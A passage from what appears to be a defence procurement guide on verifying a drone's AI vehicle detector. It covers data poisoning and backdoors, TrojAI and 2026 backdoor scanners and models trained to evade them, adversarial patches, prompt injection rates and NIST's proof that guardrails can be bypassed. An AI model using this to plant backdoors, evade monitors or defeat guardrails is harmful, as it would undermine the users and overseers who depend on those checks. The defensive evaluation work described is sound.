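JSP 936 already requires a record of where all data came from. The NSA describes how to make such a record hard to falsify. The supplier keeps a ledger that people can add to but not delete from, and protects it cryptographically so that no single person can alter the history unnoticed. For one aerial image, the ledger might show the flight, the transfer to the supplier, the worker who labelled it, the person who checked the label and every later edit. A separate list should show who had permission to change the images at each stage,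 including people who never made a change.

An evaluator can use these records to find gaps, such as a batch of images with no recorded flight or a month in which a whole department could edit the labels. After a tip-off about a worker at the labelling firm, the supplier can use the records to remove every image that person handled and retrain the model.

The ledger would not expose the bribed worker, who had permission to label images. Reese and colleagues stress that insiders can attack more easily than outsiders because they already have access. They cite a press report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code. The ledger should therefore cover the training software as well as the data.

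### Signed and versioned datasets

A hash reveals whether a file has changed, but someone who can replace the file may be able to replace the recorded hash too. A digital signature on the hash prevents this, because anyone can check it but producing it requires a secret key. The NSA advises the supplier to sign the original dataset and have each person who revises it sign the new version. Even a cropped or resized image should become a new entry if the supplier keeps it. Before each training run, software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the supplier stops the run and audits the whole database.

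Hashes are especially important for the photographs used to train the base model. Large public image collections are often lists of web addresses, and whoever controls an address can change the picture after the list is published. According to the NSA, an attacker could often gain control of enough of such a collection to poison it for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. If the curator published a hash of each picture, a developer can discard any picture that no longer matches its hash.

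A valid signature shows that nobody without the key has changed the data since the signer approved it. Like a matching hash, it does not show that the data was sound to begin with. It also does not show that the model was trained on that data, because a supplier could sign a clean dataset and train on another one. To check this, the evaluator needs a signed log of the training run that includes the hashes of the dataset and the resulting model. For a small detector, the ministry could also have an independent team repeat the training and compare the two models' behaviour. The results will rarely be identical, but a large difference would need an explanation.

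### Checking for bad samples

Next, the supplier can examine the data. The NSA recommends using software to look for statistically unusual samples before training, and repeating this cleaning before every process that adjusts the model's parameters. For the drone, a program might group images by appearance and pick out any image labelled "lorry" that closely resembles hundreds of tanks. This would probably catch many of the bribed worker's labels.

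People can also check a random sample. Suppose 100 of 50,000 training images have false labels. The chance that a check of n images includes none of the 100 is about

P(miss) = (1 − 100/50,000)ⁿ = 0.998ⁿ

A check of 500 images would miss all the false labels 37% of the time. The supplier would need to check about 1,500 images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That is practical for one small detector, provided the checkers can recognise a false label.

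Filters cannot recognise some poisoned samples. Reese and colleagues describe research on image classifiers in which each poisoned example looked ordinary and had a correct label. They also cite work on language models in which simple anomaly checks failed to stop poisoning. Strict filters can remove useful data too. If the supplier deletes every picture of a tank under unusual netting because it is a statistical outlier, the detector will get worse at finding such tanks.

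A supplier should report what its checks found and how many samples it removed. It should also have a colleague add some harmless test errors to a copy of the data, then report how many the checks caught. A report of no anomalies means little if nobody knows what the checks can detect.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to express the amount of data an attacker must poison as a percentage of the training data, which implied that large models were safer because an attacker would have to plant far more text. Souly and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested that assumption in October 2025 with the largest experiments of this kind to date.

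The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more training text, as is normal practice. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random. They tested a simple backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50.

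The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were not protected by being trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text, so a developer could have verified 99.999% of that text and still missed all of them.

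The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000, the number of poisoned samples still largely determined whether the attack succeeded. Adding clean data hardly helped in these experiments, which casts doubt on the NSA's suggestion to use it to "outnumber" poisoned samples when there are few of them. Training on clean data alone after the poisoning did slowly weaken a backdoor, by an amount that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poison.

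Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow set of simple backdoors, and more complex behaviour might require more samples. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive realistic safety training afterwards. Their largest model was small by the standards of 2026, and none of the models was an object detector, so the figure of 250 doesn't indicate how many false labels the drone's detector would tolerate. The supplier should still assess the number of suspect samples, because a low percentage is no longer reassuring.

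### An inventory of bought-in models and libraries

The supplier did not train the base model and cannot inspect most of its training data, but it can at least record exactly what it bought. This inventory, often called an AI bill of materials, lists each model, dataset and software library with its publisher, version and hash. The entry for the base model should also name any earlier model it derives from, since a backdoor can pass from one model to the next.

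The exact version matters because public model libraries are open to abuse. Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker could download a popular model, add a backdoor and upload the result under a similar name. They also report that researchers at the security company Wiz gained access to private models on Hugging Face, a large public library, through weaknesses in its set-up. The supplier can rule out a substitute by comparing the hash of its copy with the hash the original developer published elsewhere.

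The supplier can also use the inventory to identify what to inspect. Malware scanners can look for malicious code in a model file or library. Engineers can compare the model's structure with the published design, which should expose the rarer backdoors that attackers build into the structure. Neither check finds a backdoor in the parameters, because that kind of backdoor changes only their values.

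The NSA wants the base model's developer to certify that its training data contained no "known compromised data", and advises caution about any model without that assurance. The word "known" makes the assurance weak, because a developer that never checked its data could honestly sign it. The NSA itself calls filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor". A better certificate would describe the filters and include test results.

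An inventory is most useful after someone discovers a compromised component. If a researcher announces a backdoor in a particular base model, a ministry with inventories can find every affected system the same day. Before then, the ministry cannot tell from an inventory whether the components it lists are compromised.

### Scanning finished models: the TrojAI programme

If the records are insufficient, the ministry can examine the model itself. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years studying how well this works through its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026.

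For each round of tests, NIST and its partners trained a collection of models, some clean and some with backdoors. Research teams received a labelled set to develop their detectors. NIST then ran each detector on models the teams had never seen, using computers cut off from the internet. The detector had to give the probability that each model contained a backdoor. The rounds covered image classifiers, object detectors, text models, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, towards the end, large language models.

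The teams settled on two main methods. In weight analysis, software looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's parameters without running the model. This is fast and works best on small models, when the tester has clean models for comparison. In trigger inversion, software runs the model and searches for an input change that would set off a backdoor. This takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew.

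NIST came to score the detectors mainly by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows results for five rounds.

| Round | Models | Detectors above the cut-off | Their average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 14, from 2 teams | 0.90 |
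| Text sentiment, April 2021 | 504 | 8, from 3 teams | 0.91 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 70, from 10 teams | 0.91 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 96, from 6 teams | 0.92 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 10, from 1 team | 0.90 |

The averages overstate the field's performance, because the analysts included only detectors that had already reached 0.85 and met a second standard. The number of teams that passed is more informative, and only one did in the harder object detection round of February 2023, the round closest to the drone case. The analysts relaxed the requirements to study two other teams, which averaged 0.76 and 0.72.

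In the August 2022 round, the selected detectors correctly judged only 67% of the models with a backdoor that made them mislabel an object, compared with 89% of the other models. The bribed worker's backdoor is of this kind, because it makes the drone mislabel tanks as lorries.

Many detectors also did well only on the kind of model they had been developed on. Several that scored highly in one image classification round did poorly on models from the next, and moving from images to text took substantial new work. A ministry checking a single vehicle-detection model will not have hundreds of labelled examples of similar models. Later TrojAI rounds came closer to this situation. Some gave teams only one clean and one backdoored model, and most teams managed to adapt their methods.

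Clean models also caused false alarms. A model can learn a shortcut from unpoisoned data, such as associating cows with grass, and a scanner may report that shortcut as a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". A supplier should not dismiss such an alarm too quickly, since an enemy could exploit a natural weakness just as well as a planted one.

False alarms matter more outside the laboratory, where backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose a scanner catches 85% of models with backdoors but also flags 10% of clean ones. If ten models in 1,000 had backdoors, it would flag eight or nine of them and 99 clean models, so more than nine alarms in ten would be false. A model that passed the scan would have about a one in 600 chance of having a backdoor, down from one in 100, as long as the attacker had not prepared for the scanner.

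With language models, detection depended heavily on the kind of backdoor. In one round, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0 on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. The programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues regard large language models as an unsolved problem.

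A supplier that finds a backdoor may want to repair the model instead of discarding it. TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

F = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀ × A₁/A₀

S is how often the attack succeeds and A is the model's ordinary accuracy, with subscript 0 for before the repair and 1 for after. If a repair cut the attack's success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, F would be 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. That is a fairly high score even though the attack would still work one time in five, so the ministry should ask for S₁ itself. One method scored above 0.9 on image classifiers, but the leading entry on language models reached only 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely. For a small detector, retraining from a trusted base model is safer than repair.

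### Scanners published in 2026

Newer scanners concentrate on language models that anyone can download. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor. It relies on three tendencies of backdoored models: they give unusual attention to the trigger, they tend to reproduce fragments of the data that planted it, and they often respond to an incomplete version of it. The last tendency makes the search much easier, because if one word of a three-word trigger were enough, the scanner would have 50,000 possibilities to search instead of 125 trillion.

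*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample. Even if the true false alarm rate were one in five, the scanner would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about once in 18 attempts.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It reports that the scanner works less well when the backdoor's output varies, and may miss some kinds of backdoor. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a ministry that uses a commercial model over a network cannot run it and would have to ask the developer to do so.

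Another method looks for prompts related in meaning to a backdoor's trigger. In tests on third-party models, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports finding such prompts, though they did not set off the backdoor. A red team could use them as a lead but would still have to find the trigger to prove that a backdoor exists.

Attackers can also study published scanners. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a rule for reading part of a backdoor's trigger directly from a model's parameters. Khilar fixed the rule before building new backdoors to test it. It worked on 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, but failed on models trained to evade it. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) presents a scanner for image models and similarly reports that attackers who knew the method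 got some of their models past it. A supplier that offers a clear scan as evidence should therefore say whether anyone has tested the scanner against an attacker who knew how it worked.

The supplier can make scanning more effective by keeping an untouched copy of the base model. TrojAI's evaluators found it much easier to detect a backdoor added in fine-tuning when they could compare the model with its clean original. This would help against the bribed worker, but not against a backdoor already in the base model, because both copies would contain it.

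### Retraining on data from the field

All of this evidence describes one version of the detector. The NSA says that verification and validation are necessary each time new data or user feedback enters the model, and that this data needs the same security as the original training data. For the drone, the new data is footage of places where the enemy operates.

Signatures do little to stop an enemy from poisoning the data by parking decoys where the drone will film them, because the image is genuine, the aircraft signs it correctly and the ledger records a real flight. The danger is greater if the supplier saves money by using the detector's own output as labels, since a tank that the detector misclassified as a lorry would then be labelled a lorry in the training data.

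The supplier needs to confirm the content by other means. For data collected from the web, the NSA suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all of them. For the drone, the supplier could similarly accept a label only when a second sensor, a later flight or a human analyst confirms it. This will slow retraining and exclude some useful pictures. The supplier could also limit how many images come from any one place or day. A fixed number would be better than a percentage if the findings of Souly and colleagues apply to images.

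New footage should stay in a separate store until someone other than the person who collected it approves it. After retraining, the supplier should repeat the scan, compare the new version with the old on test images that have never left its premises, and keep the old version ready to reinstall. Monitoring in service may reveal a sudden change in behaviour after an update, but a backdoor causes no change until the enemy uses the trigger. If the supplier later learns that a batch of footage was bad, it will need to know which versions of the detector were trained on it and which aircraft carry them.

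## Testing resistance to adversarial inputs

Testers can try adversarial inputs and count the errors, although they cannot search for every hidden backdoor. The supplier's evidence therefore consists mainly of measurements, and the ministry has to know exactly what each one measured.

### Four measures of resistance

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model gets right, such as the vehicle detector's 95%. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker may alter each input within a stated limit. The attack success rate is the share of previously correct answers that the attack turns into errors. If the attack never corrects a mistake by accident, then

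attack success rate = (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy

The fourth measure is the loss of mission performance, such as how many more columns of vehicles the drone fails to report.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND trained a simple classifier on a public set of small pictures for their study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. It classified 73% of clean pictures correctly. An attacker with the full model cut that to 8%, and one who had to collect other training data and guessed the model's structure wrongly still cut it to 18%. A report could present the result of the attack with the full model as 8% accuracy, a fall of 65 points or an attack success rate of 89%. Secrecy preserved only ten points of this model's accuracy, though the RAND team warns that the figure will vary from case to case.

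The table gives invented results for the drone's detector, with two sizes of printed panel and two levels of access. The last column shows how often the drone would report a convoy of five vehicles, assuming that it needs to detect only one of them and that the misses are independent.

| Panel per vehicle | Attacker's access | Vehicles detected | Attack success rate | Columns reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
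| None | None | 95% | – | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 m² | Black box | 90% | 5% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 m² | White box | 76% | 20% | 99.9% |
| 2 m² | Black box | 57% | 40% | 98.5% |
| 2 m² | White box | 19% | 80% | 65% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise "90% detection under attack" and a critic could truthfully put the figure at 19%, so a detection rate means little unless it is given with the size of the panel and the attacker's access. The table's last column looks reassuring except in the bottom row, where the drone would report only 19% of five-vehicle columns if one panel design hid either all the vehicles or none.

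The limit on what the attacker may change also has to suit the attack. On a widely used image benchmark, the attacker may change every colour value in a picture by up to 8 steps out of 255, or about 3%, which a person would barely notice. But a printed panel changes a small area completely and leaves the rest alone, so a good score on the benchmark is weak evidence that a system can resist panels.

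Two measures from one test can also disagree about which attack is stronger. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) pasted patterns onto the roofs of cars in aerial images. They measured the detector's mean average precision (mAP), which accounts for missed vehicles, false alarms and badly placed boxes, and its confidence that a vehicle was present. One pattern cut mAP from 56% to 6.0% and confidence by 73%. Another cut mAP further, to 4.1%, but confidence by only 54%.

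Woo and Lee's experiment also shows why a test needs a control. A random pattern of the same size cut mAP to 20%. They attribute the drop mainly to the designed patterns, but for the first of those two roof patterns, about 36 of the 50 points lost would have been lost with any pattern in that place. A red team that reports a fall in detection should also report how far a plain or random panel lowers it. If the difference is small, the enemy needs no knowledge of machine learning, and keeping the model secret will not help.

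### Attacks designed for the defence

Suppose the supplier adds software that finds printed panels and masks them before the image reaches the detector. The software masks every panel in last year's collection, and the detector scores 93%. An enemy who knew about the software would look for a panel it misses. The test on the old collection gives almost no information about whether such a panel exists, so a serious evaluation uses adaptive attacks, in which the tester looks for one too.

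Many published defences have failed when other researchers retested them with adaptive attacks. RobustBench, a public benchmark that tracks progress in this field, counts more than 3,000 papers and says it is still unclear which approaches work and which only led people to overestimate robustness. According to its documentation, some kinds of defence often make one family of attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust.

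Testing a model with attacks gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, which is its accuracy against the worst possible attack. If the best attack so far leaves the model with 70% accuracy, its robust accuracy is 70% or less. A better attack could lower the figure, so the effort put into the attack matters as much as the result.

Adaptive attacks take a long time, and no two teams do them alike, which makes products hard to compare. RobustBench therefore runs a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, called AutoAttack, on every model. Its maintainers argue that this gives an accurate estimate of robustness for most models that meet certain restrictions. They also accept adaptive evaluations from outsiders and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. A ministry could likewise use a fixed set of attacks to compare bidders, then run an adaptive attack on the product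 it intends to buy.

### GARD and the Armory test platform

DARPA started an earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), partly because early evaluations were weak. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, defences worked only against particular attacks, and the usual measures of robustness were often too simple to be relevant to security. The programme aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable and to build defences against broad categories of attack.

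Researchers in DARPA's GARD programme built Armory, a virtual platform on which a developer can test a defence against known attacks in realistic scenarios, change the scenario and repeat the test exactly. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing and defending models that began outside GARD and that the programme worked to improve (DARPA, 2021). The programme also released a set of photographs of printed patches in real scenes, and "test dummies", sample defences for evaluators to practise on.

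DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that GARD was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024, with a final budget request of $10 million and none for 2025. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. A DARPA official called the resulting defences state of the art, but the programme's public summary lists test tools, data and training material as its products, and no defence that holds against broad categories of attack. GARD's most durable result seems to be better testing. DARPA's next programme, SABER, involves attacking complete vehicles in the field instead of developing defences.

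### Adversarial training and its cost

Of the defences that have held up best, the most common is adversarial training. At each step of training, software searches for the alteration that most increases the model's error on an image, then adjusts the model to give the right answer on the altered image. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

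where x is an image, y its correct label, δ an alteration, Δ the set of alterations allowed and L the error. The developer has to choose Δ in advance. A model trained against faint changes to every pixel may have learned nothing useful about printed panels.

Models have made real but incomplete progress on RobustBench's best-known test, which uses the same kind of small pictures as the RAND experiment and the limit of 8/255. In the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's copy of the results table, which has entries up to 2024, the top model has 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.07% under attack. Newer models may have passed it, so a supplier who cites the benchmark in a bid should give the date. Even this model got more than a quarter of the pictures wrong when attacked with nearly invisible changes, although the pictures were only 32 pixels wide and had ten possible answers.

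The price is lower accuracy on ordinary days. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, put the loss of clean accuracy from direct adversarial training at up to 20%, and cite one defence for object detectors that cost 36% of clean mAP. Whether the bargain is worth it depends on how often the enemy attacks. Suppose the ordinary detector finds 95% of bare vehicles and 20% of those with panels, while a hardened one finds 80% and 60%. If a share q of vehicles carry panels, the two find equally many when

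95 − 75q = 80 − 20q, so q ≈ 0.27

When q is below 27%, the ordinary detector finds more vehicles. But the enemy chooses q, and can raise it to 100% for the one attack that matters. A commander who could switch between the two detectors would do better than one who had to choose between them at purchase.

Adversarial training also needs a lot of data, and labelled aerial images are scarce. The defence in *ARMOR* is designed for training sets of fewer than 1,000 images. It blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes for part of the training and puts random patches on the vehicles. Wang, Lau and colleagues tested it against attackers with and without knowledge of the defence. The detector kept an average confidence above 0.90 on clean images, and under attack its confidence was up to 0.32 higher than with the best rival defences. Trials with printed patches gave consistent results.

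That is closer to the drone's case than most published work, and its use of informed attackers is a strength. However, the main tests used a fixed camera over a street, the same people designed the defence and the attacks, and confidence is not the same as detection. A supplier who adopted the method would still need to run tests from a moving aircraft and count the missed vehicles.

### Certified robustness

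A certificate gives a mathematical guarantee that no alteration to the input below a certain size can change the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. RobustBench's documentation expresses doubts about defences but makes an exception for those with such guarantees.

Randomised smoothing is the best-known way to obtain one. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. If the winning answer has a large enough lead, it must still win. The guaranteed radius is

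R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is a lower limit on the probability of the winning answer, and p_B is an upper limit on that of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Both probabilities are estimates from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

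Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has σ = 0.5, and the classifier answers "tank" on at least 90% of copies and anything else on at most 10%. Then

R = 0.25 × [1.28 − (−1.28)] = 0.64

The radius is a distance between two images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, which already exceeds the guaranteed radius. A panel that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of their 1,200 colour values by half the scale produces a distance of 0.5 × √1,200, or about 17, which is 27 times the radius.

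The guarantee is correct, but it covers faint changes spread over the picture and almost nothing that an enemy crew could do to a tank. It also doesn't cover shadows or a change of viewing angle, because they alter too many pixels. Wang, Lau and colleagues call the method impractical for detectors because it needs thousands of runs per frame. They also mention a certified defence against patches on objects, but it fails when there are several patches or a large one. A ministry that receives a certificate should ask for the radius in physical terms, such as the largest panel it covers.

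### From digital images to printed panels

Laboratory attacks often work almost perfectly on stored images. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, attackers with complete knowledge of three detection models used digital patches to reduce detection to nearly zero on all three. The team then printed patches, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. The patches disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The models were poorly suited to the test, though, because two had not been designed for desert and one often labelled the Jeep as a building even without a patch.

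Later work found effects from further away. Woo and Lee, crediting an earlier publication, give results from a building about 40 metres high and a drone at 60 metres. *CDUPatch* (2025) reports vehicles that consistently went undetected at distances from 10 to 80 metres, though the effect varied with patch size, angle and vehicle heading.

Distance matters mainly because it determines how many pixels the panel fills. If each pixel covers 2 centimetres of ground from 100 metres, a panel one metre wide is 50 pixels across. From 400 metres it is about 12 pixels across, but a lens with four times the magnification would bring it back to 50. A sharper camera therefore helps the drone see tanks but also gives the detector a clearer view of the enemy's pattern. All the successful attacks described above took place at less than 100 metres, the distance at which the drone's ODD begins. They therefore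 don't show whether such attacks would work within the ODD, and the supplier has to test this with the drone's own camera.

An attack can also fail when the viewing angle changes. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) rebuilt real scenes as three-dimensional computer models, placed a fixed patch in them and viewed it from many positions. In seven scenes where they also took real photographs, attack success in the model agreed with the photographs 99.3% of the time, against 93.5% for the usual method of warping a flat patch and pasting it into a picture. The flat method's worst errors were from close up and at a slant, where it predicted frequent success but the printed patch almost never worked. Across 87 other scenes, attacks that succeeded from the original viewpoint often failed from other positions.

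For the drone, testers could use such a model to map the heights and angles at which a panel works before paying for flights. The map would also reveal whether a supplier had tested only from directions where the panel fails. The method assumes a mostly still scene and a flat panel, so moving vehicles still need a field trial.

Simulated weather did little to weaken the attack in Woo and Lee's tests. When they added artificial rain, fog, snow and changes of light to their test images, the detector's mAP without any attack fell from 56% to 34%. With one of the designed roof patterns, it rose only from 6% to 7%.

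Real sunlight had a clearer effect on the attack. In the field tests, the detector's confidence with a patch ranged from 20% to 75% of its confidence without one. In the car park it was 21% in one test in shade, and 51% and 75% in two tests in sun. If the detector normally reports a car with confidence 0.9 and the operator's screen shows anything above 0.5, a car at 20% of normal confidence disappears from the screen and a car at 75% stays on it. Patches laid around the car did best on stored images but did worse outdoors than patches on the roof, so a red team that took only its best digital attack to the field would have underestimated the danger.

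### Time and multiple sensors

A drone films a vehicle over many frames, so an adversarial patch has to keep working from one frame to the next. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a patch succeeded on 99% of frames, the detector would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds of video at 30 frames a second (1/(0.01 × 30)). That figure is an average. If the failures are clustered because the patch fails only at one viewing angle, the drone could fly past without detecting the vehicle at all.

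Commercial cars offer the best evidence on complete products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models against published attacks designed to stop cars from detecting road signs. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Yet some attacks worked every time against one car's sign recognition function, including an attack whose inventors had reported a success rate below 20%. The average across cars therefore greatly understates that car's vulnerability to these attacks.

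One likely reason for the failures is that the cars' software stores a detected sign until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign needs to succeed only once. Drone software that keeps each detected tank on the map would likewise make real tanks harder to hide and decoys more effective, so the supplier should test both kinds of attack.

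Adding other types of sensor can also help. A printed pattern does not affect radar, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attack would affect only one type of sensor at a time. They tested radar separately by adding simulated metal reflectors to vehicles in radar images, which cut mAP from 57% to 32%. After they retrained the model on such images, mAP recovered to 56%. This result is encouraging for defence against a known attack, but they did not then adapt the attack to the retrained model.

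The assumption about single sensors no longer holds for ordinary and infrared cameras, because *CDUPatch* deceived detectors that use both. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a review, finds that attacks now extend to tracking and to paired visible and infrared sensing, and argues for testing the whole surveillance system over time instead of a single model on a single image. Sensors can also fail together without any attack. The RAND study cites the fatal Uber test-car accident of 2018, in which two of three sensor systems failed to identify a pedestrian with a bicycle, so a majority vote would have been wrong. The drone's supplier should therefore test the combined output against an attacker who knows how the software combines the sensor data.

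### Whether field conditions protect the system

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. The attacker needs a lot of knowledge, cannot control the camera's angle or height, and at long range would need a pattern the size of a football field. Ordinary camouflage is often cheaper and more effective. The results on commercial cars support this view.

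DARPA is more cautious and treats the risk to fielded systems as largely unknown, because nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. A failed attack on one Jeep with three ill-suited models is too little evidence to determine that risk, and later results at 40 to 80 metres suggest that the limit found in that trial does not apply generally.

The cautious view is the better basis for buying the drone. Field conditions weaken many attacks, but the effect varies so much between products that a supplier cannot use someone else's test to claim the same benefit. The RAND team itself recommends that the Pentagon measure attack rates on the models it uses. If panels fail and cheap netting succeeds in those tests, the ministry will know where to spend its money.

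### Prompt injection as a measured rate

The same measures apply, with some changes, to a language model that summarises captured documents. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary documents the model summarises correctly. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a planted instruction has its intended effect, such as leaving a brigade out of the summary. The tester also needs to measure how well the model does its normal work with the defence switched on, because a filter that rejects half of all documents would stop many attacks but make the model useless.

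The number of attempts takes the place of the panel's size. Suppose a planted instruction works 2% of the time. An enemy who leaves 50 such documents to be captured would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

if the attempts are independent. An enemy who can practise on a copy of the model will do better, by planting only the wording that worked. "A 2% attack success rate" and "a 64% chance of being deceived this week" can describe the same system, and a supplier should report both the rate per attempt and the rate within a stated number of attempts.

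In published tests, AI agents, which can act as well as write, resist attacks poorly. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) cites work by Zou and colleagues from the same year that found a nearly perfect success rate for prompt-based attacks on agents built on language models. A persistent attacker can reach such a rate even if few individual attempts succeed. The success rate over repeated attempts matters more to a defence buyer than the rate per attempt, because an enemy will keep trying after a failure.

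### What the NIST proof shows

In May 2026, *IEEE Security & Privacy* published a paper by Apostol Vassilev, the NIST scientist who led the work on the agency's vocabulary of attacks. The paper mainly presents a proof about guardrails, which are the rules, filters and monitors that keep a model within its owner's policy. In June, NIST announced that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

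The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's later version of a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. It treats any guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. Vassilev takes a prompt x that the policy blocks and considers the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many blocked prompts, the statement must be true for some of them.

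Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one such prompt. A simple program could then go through all prompts and all proofs in order of length until the checker accepted a proof for some prompt, and output that prompt. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write, or 30 bits when n is one billion. So when n is large, the program is far shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

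The theorem therefore establishes that, for any checker, there is a truth about blocked prompts that it cannot verify. Vassilev and NIST conclude from this that some prompt will always get past any guardrails, but the theorem alone does not establish that. The truth in the proof concerns the length of a program, and a filter can block a prompt without verifying that truth. A finite filter could also let nothing through by refusing every prompt, though nobody could then use the model. Stronger support for NIST's conclusion comes from the rest of the paper, which describes the many ways to disguise an intention in human language, and from the long record of successful attacks.

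A second theorem extends the argument to real models, which limit the length of prompts. That limit is too large for anyone to test every possible prompt. Neither theorem provides a way to find harmful prompts or shows how rare they are, and neither covers printed panels or object detectors.

NIST draws three recommendations from the work: red teams should search constantly for new prompts, developers should update guardrails with each discovery, and systems should limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack take more resources than the attacker has. A contract for the document model can therefore require the supplier to report how many hours a skilled team needed to find a working injection, how soon the supplier blocked it, and what the model could have done in the meantime. It should not require proof that prompt injection is impossible.

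## Showing that the model is protected against theft and copying

In the invented test results for the drone, two square metres of printed panel per vehicle cut detection to 57% when the attacker saw only the detector's outputs, and to 19% when the attacker had the full model. A supplier that wants to claim the 57% figure has to show that the enemy will not get hold of the model. The enemy could steal the stored parameters from the supplier or from a company that hosts the model, collect enough of the model's outputs to train a copy, or capture equipment that carries it.

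### What each route gives the enemy

Someone who steals the detector's parameters can run their own copy of it. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights* ("weights" is another word for parameters), points out that this takes little more than computing power and the model's structure, which the parameters may reveal. The thief can test panels on the copy as often as they like, with no query limit and nobody watching, until they find one that hides a tank.

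An attacker can collect a model's answers and use them to build a substitute, which will make some different mistakes but may be good enough for the attacker's purposes. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that object detectors and route planners for self-driving cars can be copied this way, and that the copies make it easier to alter road signs so that the cars misread them.

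An enemy that captures a drone may obtain the model's parameters along with the camera and the computer that runs them. Even if the parameters stay encrypted, the enemy can use a working drone to test how it responds to a tank fitted with different panels.

Theft can also expose the training data. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which extracted models helped attackers infer sensitive data. An enemy might notice that the detector does unusually well on pictures of one base, and conclude that someone had photographed it. If the detector has a label for a vehicle the enemy has never shown in public, the enemy can sometimes tell from the label alone that the ministry has pictures of it. Under JSP 936, a model built from classified data has at least the same classification as the data, so each drone could be taking classified material over enemy territory.

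### RAND's security levels for stored parameters

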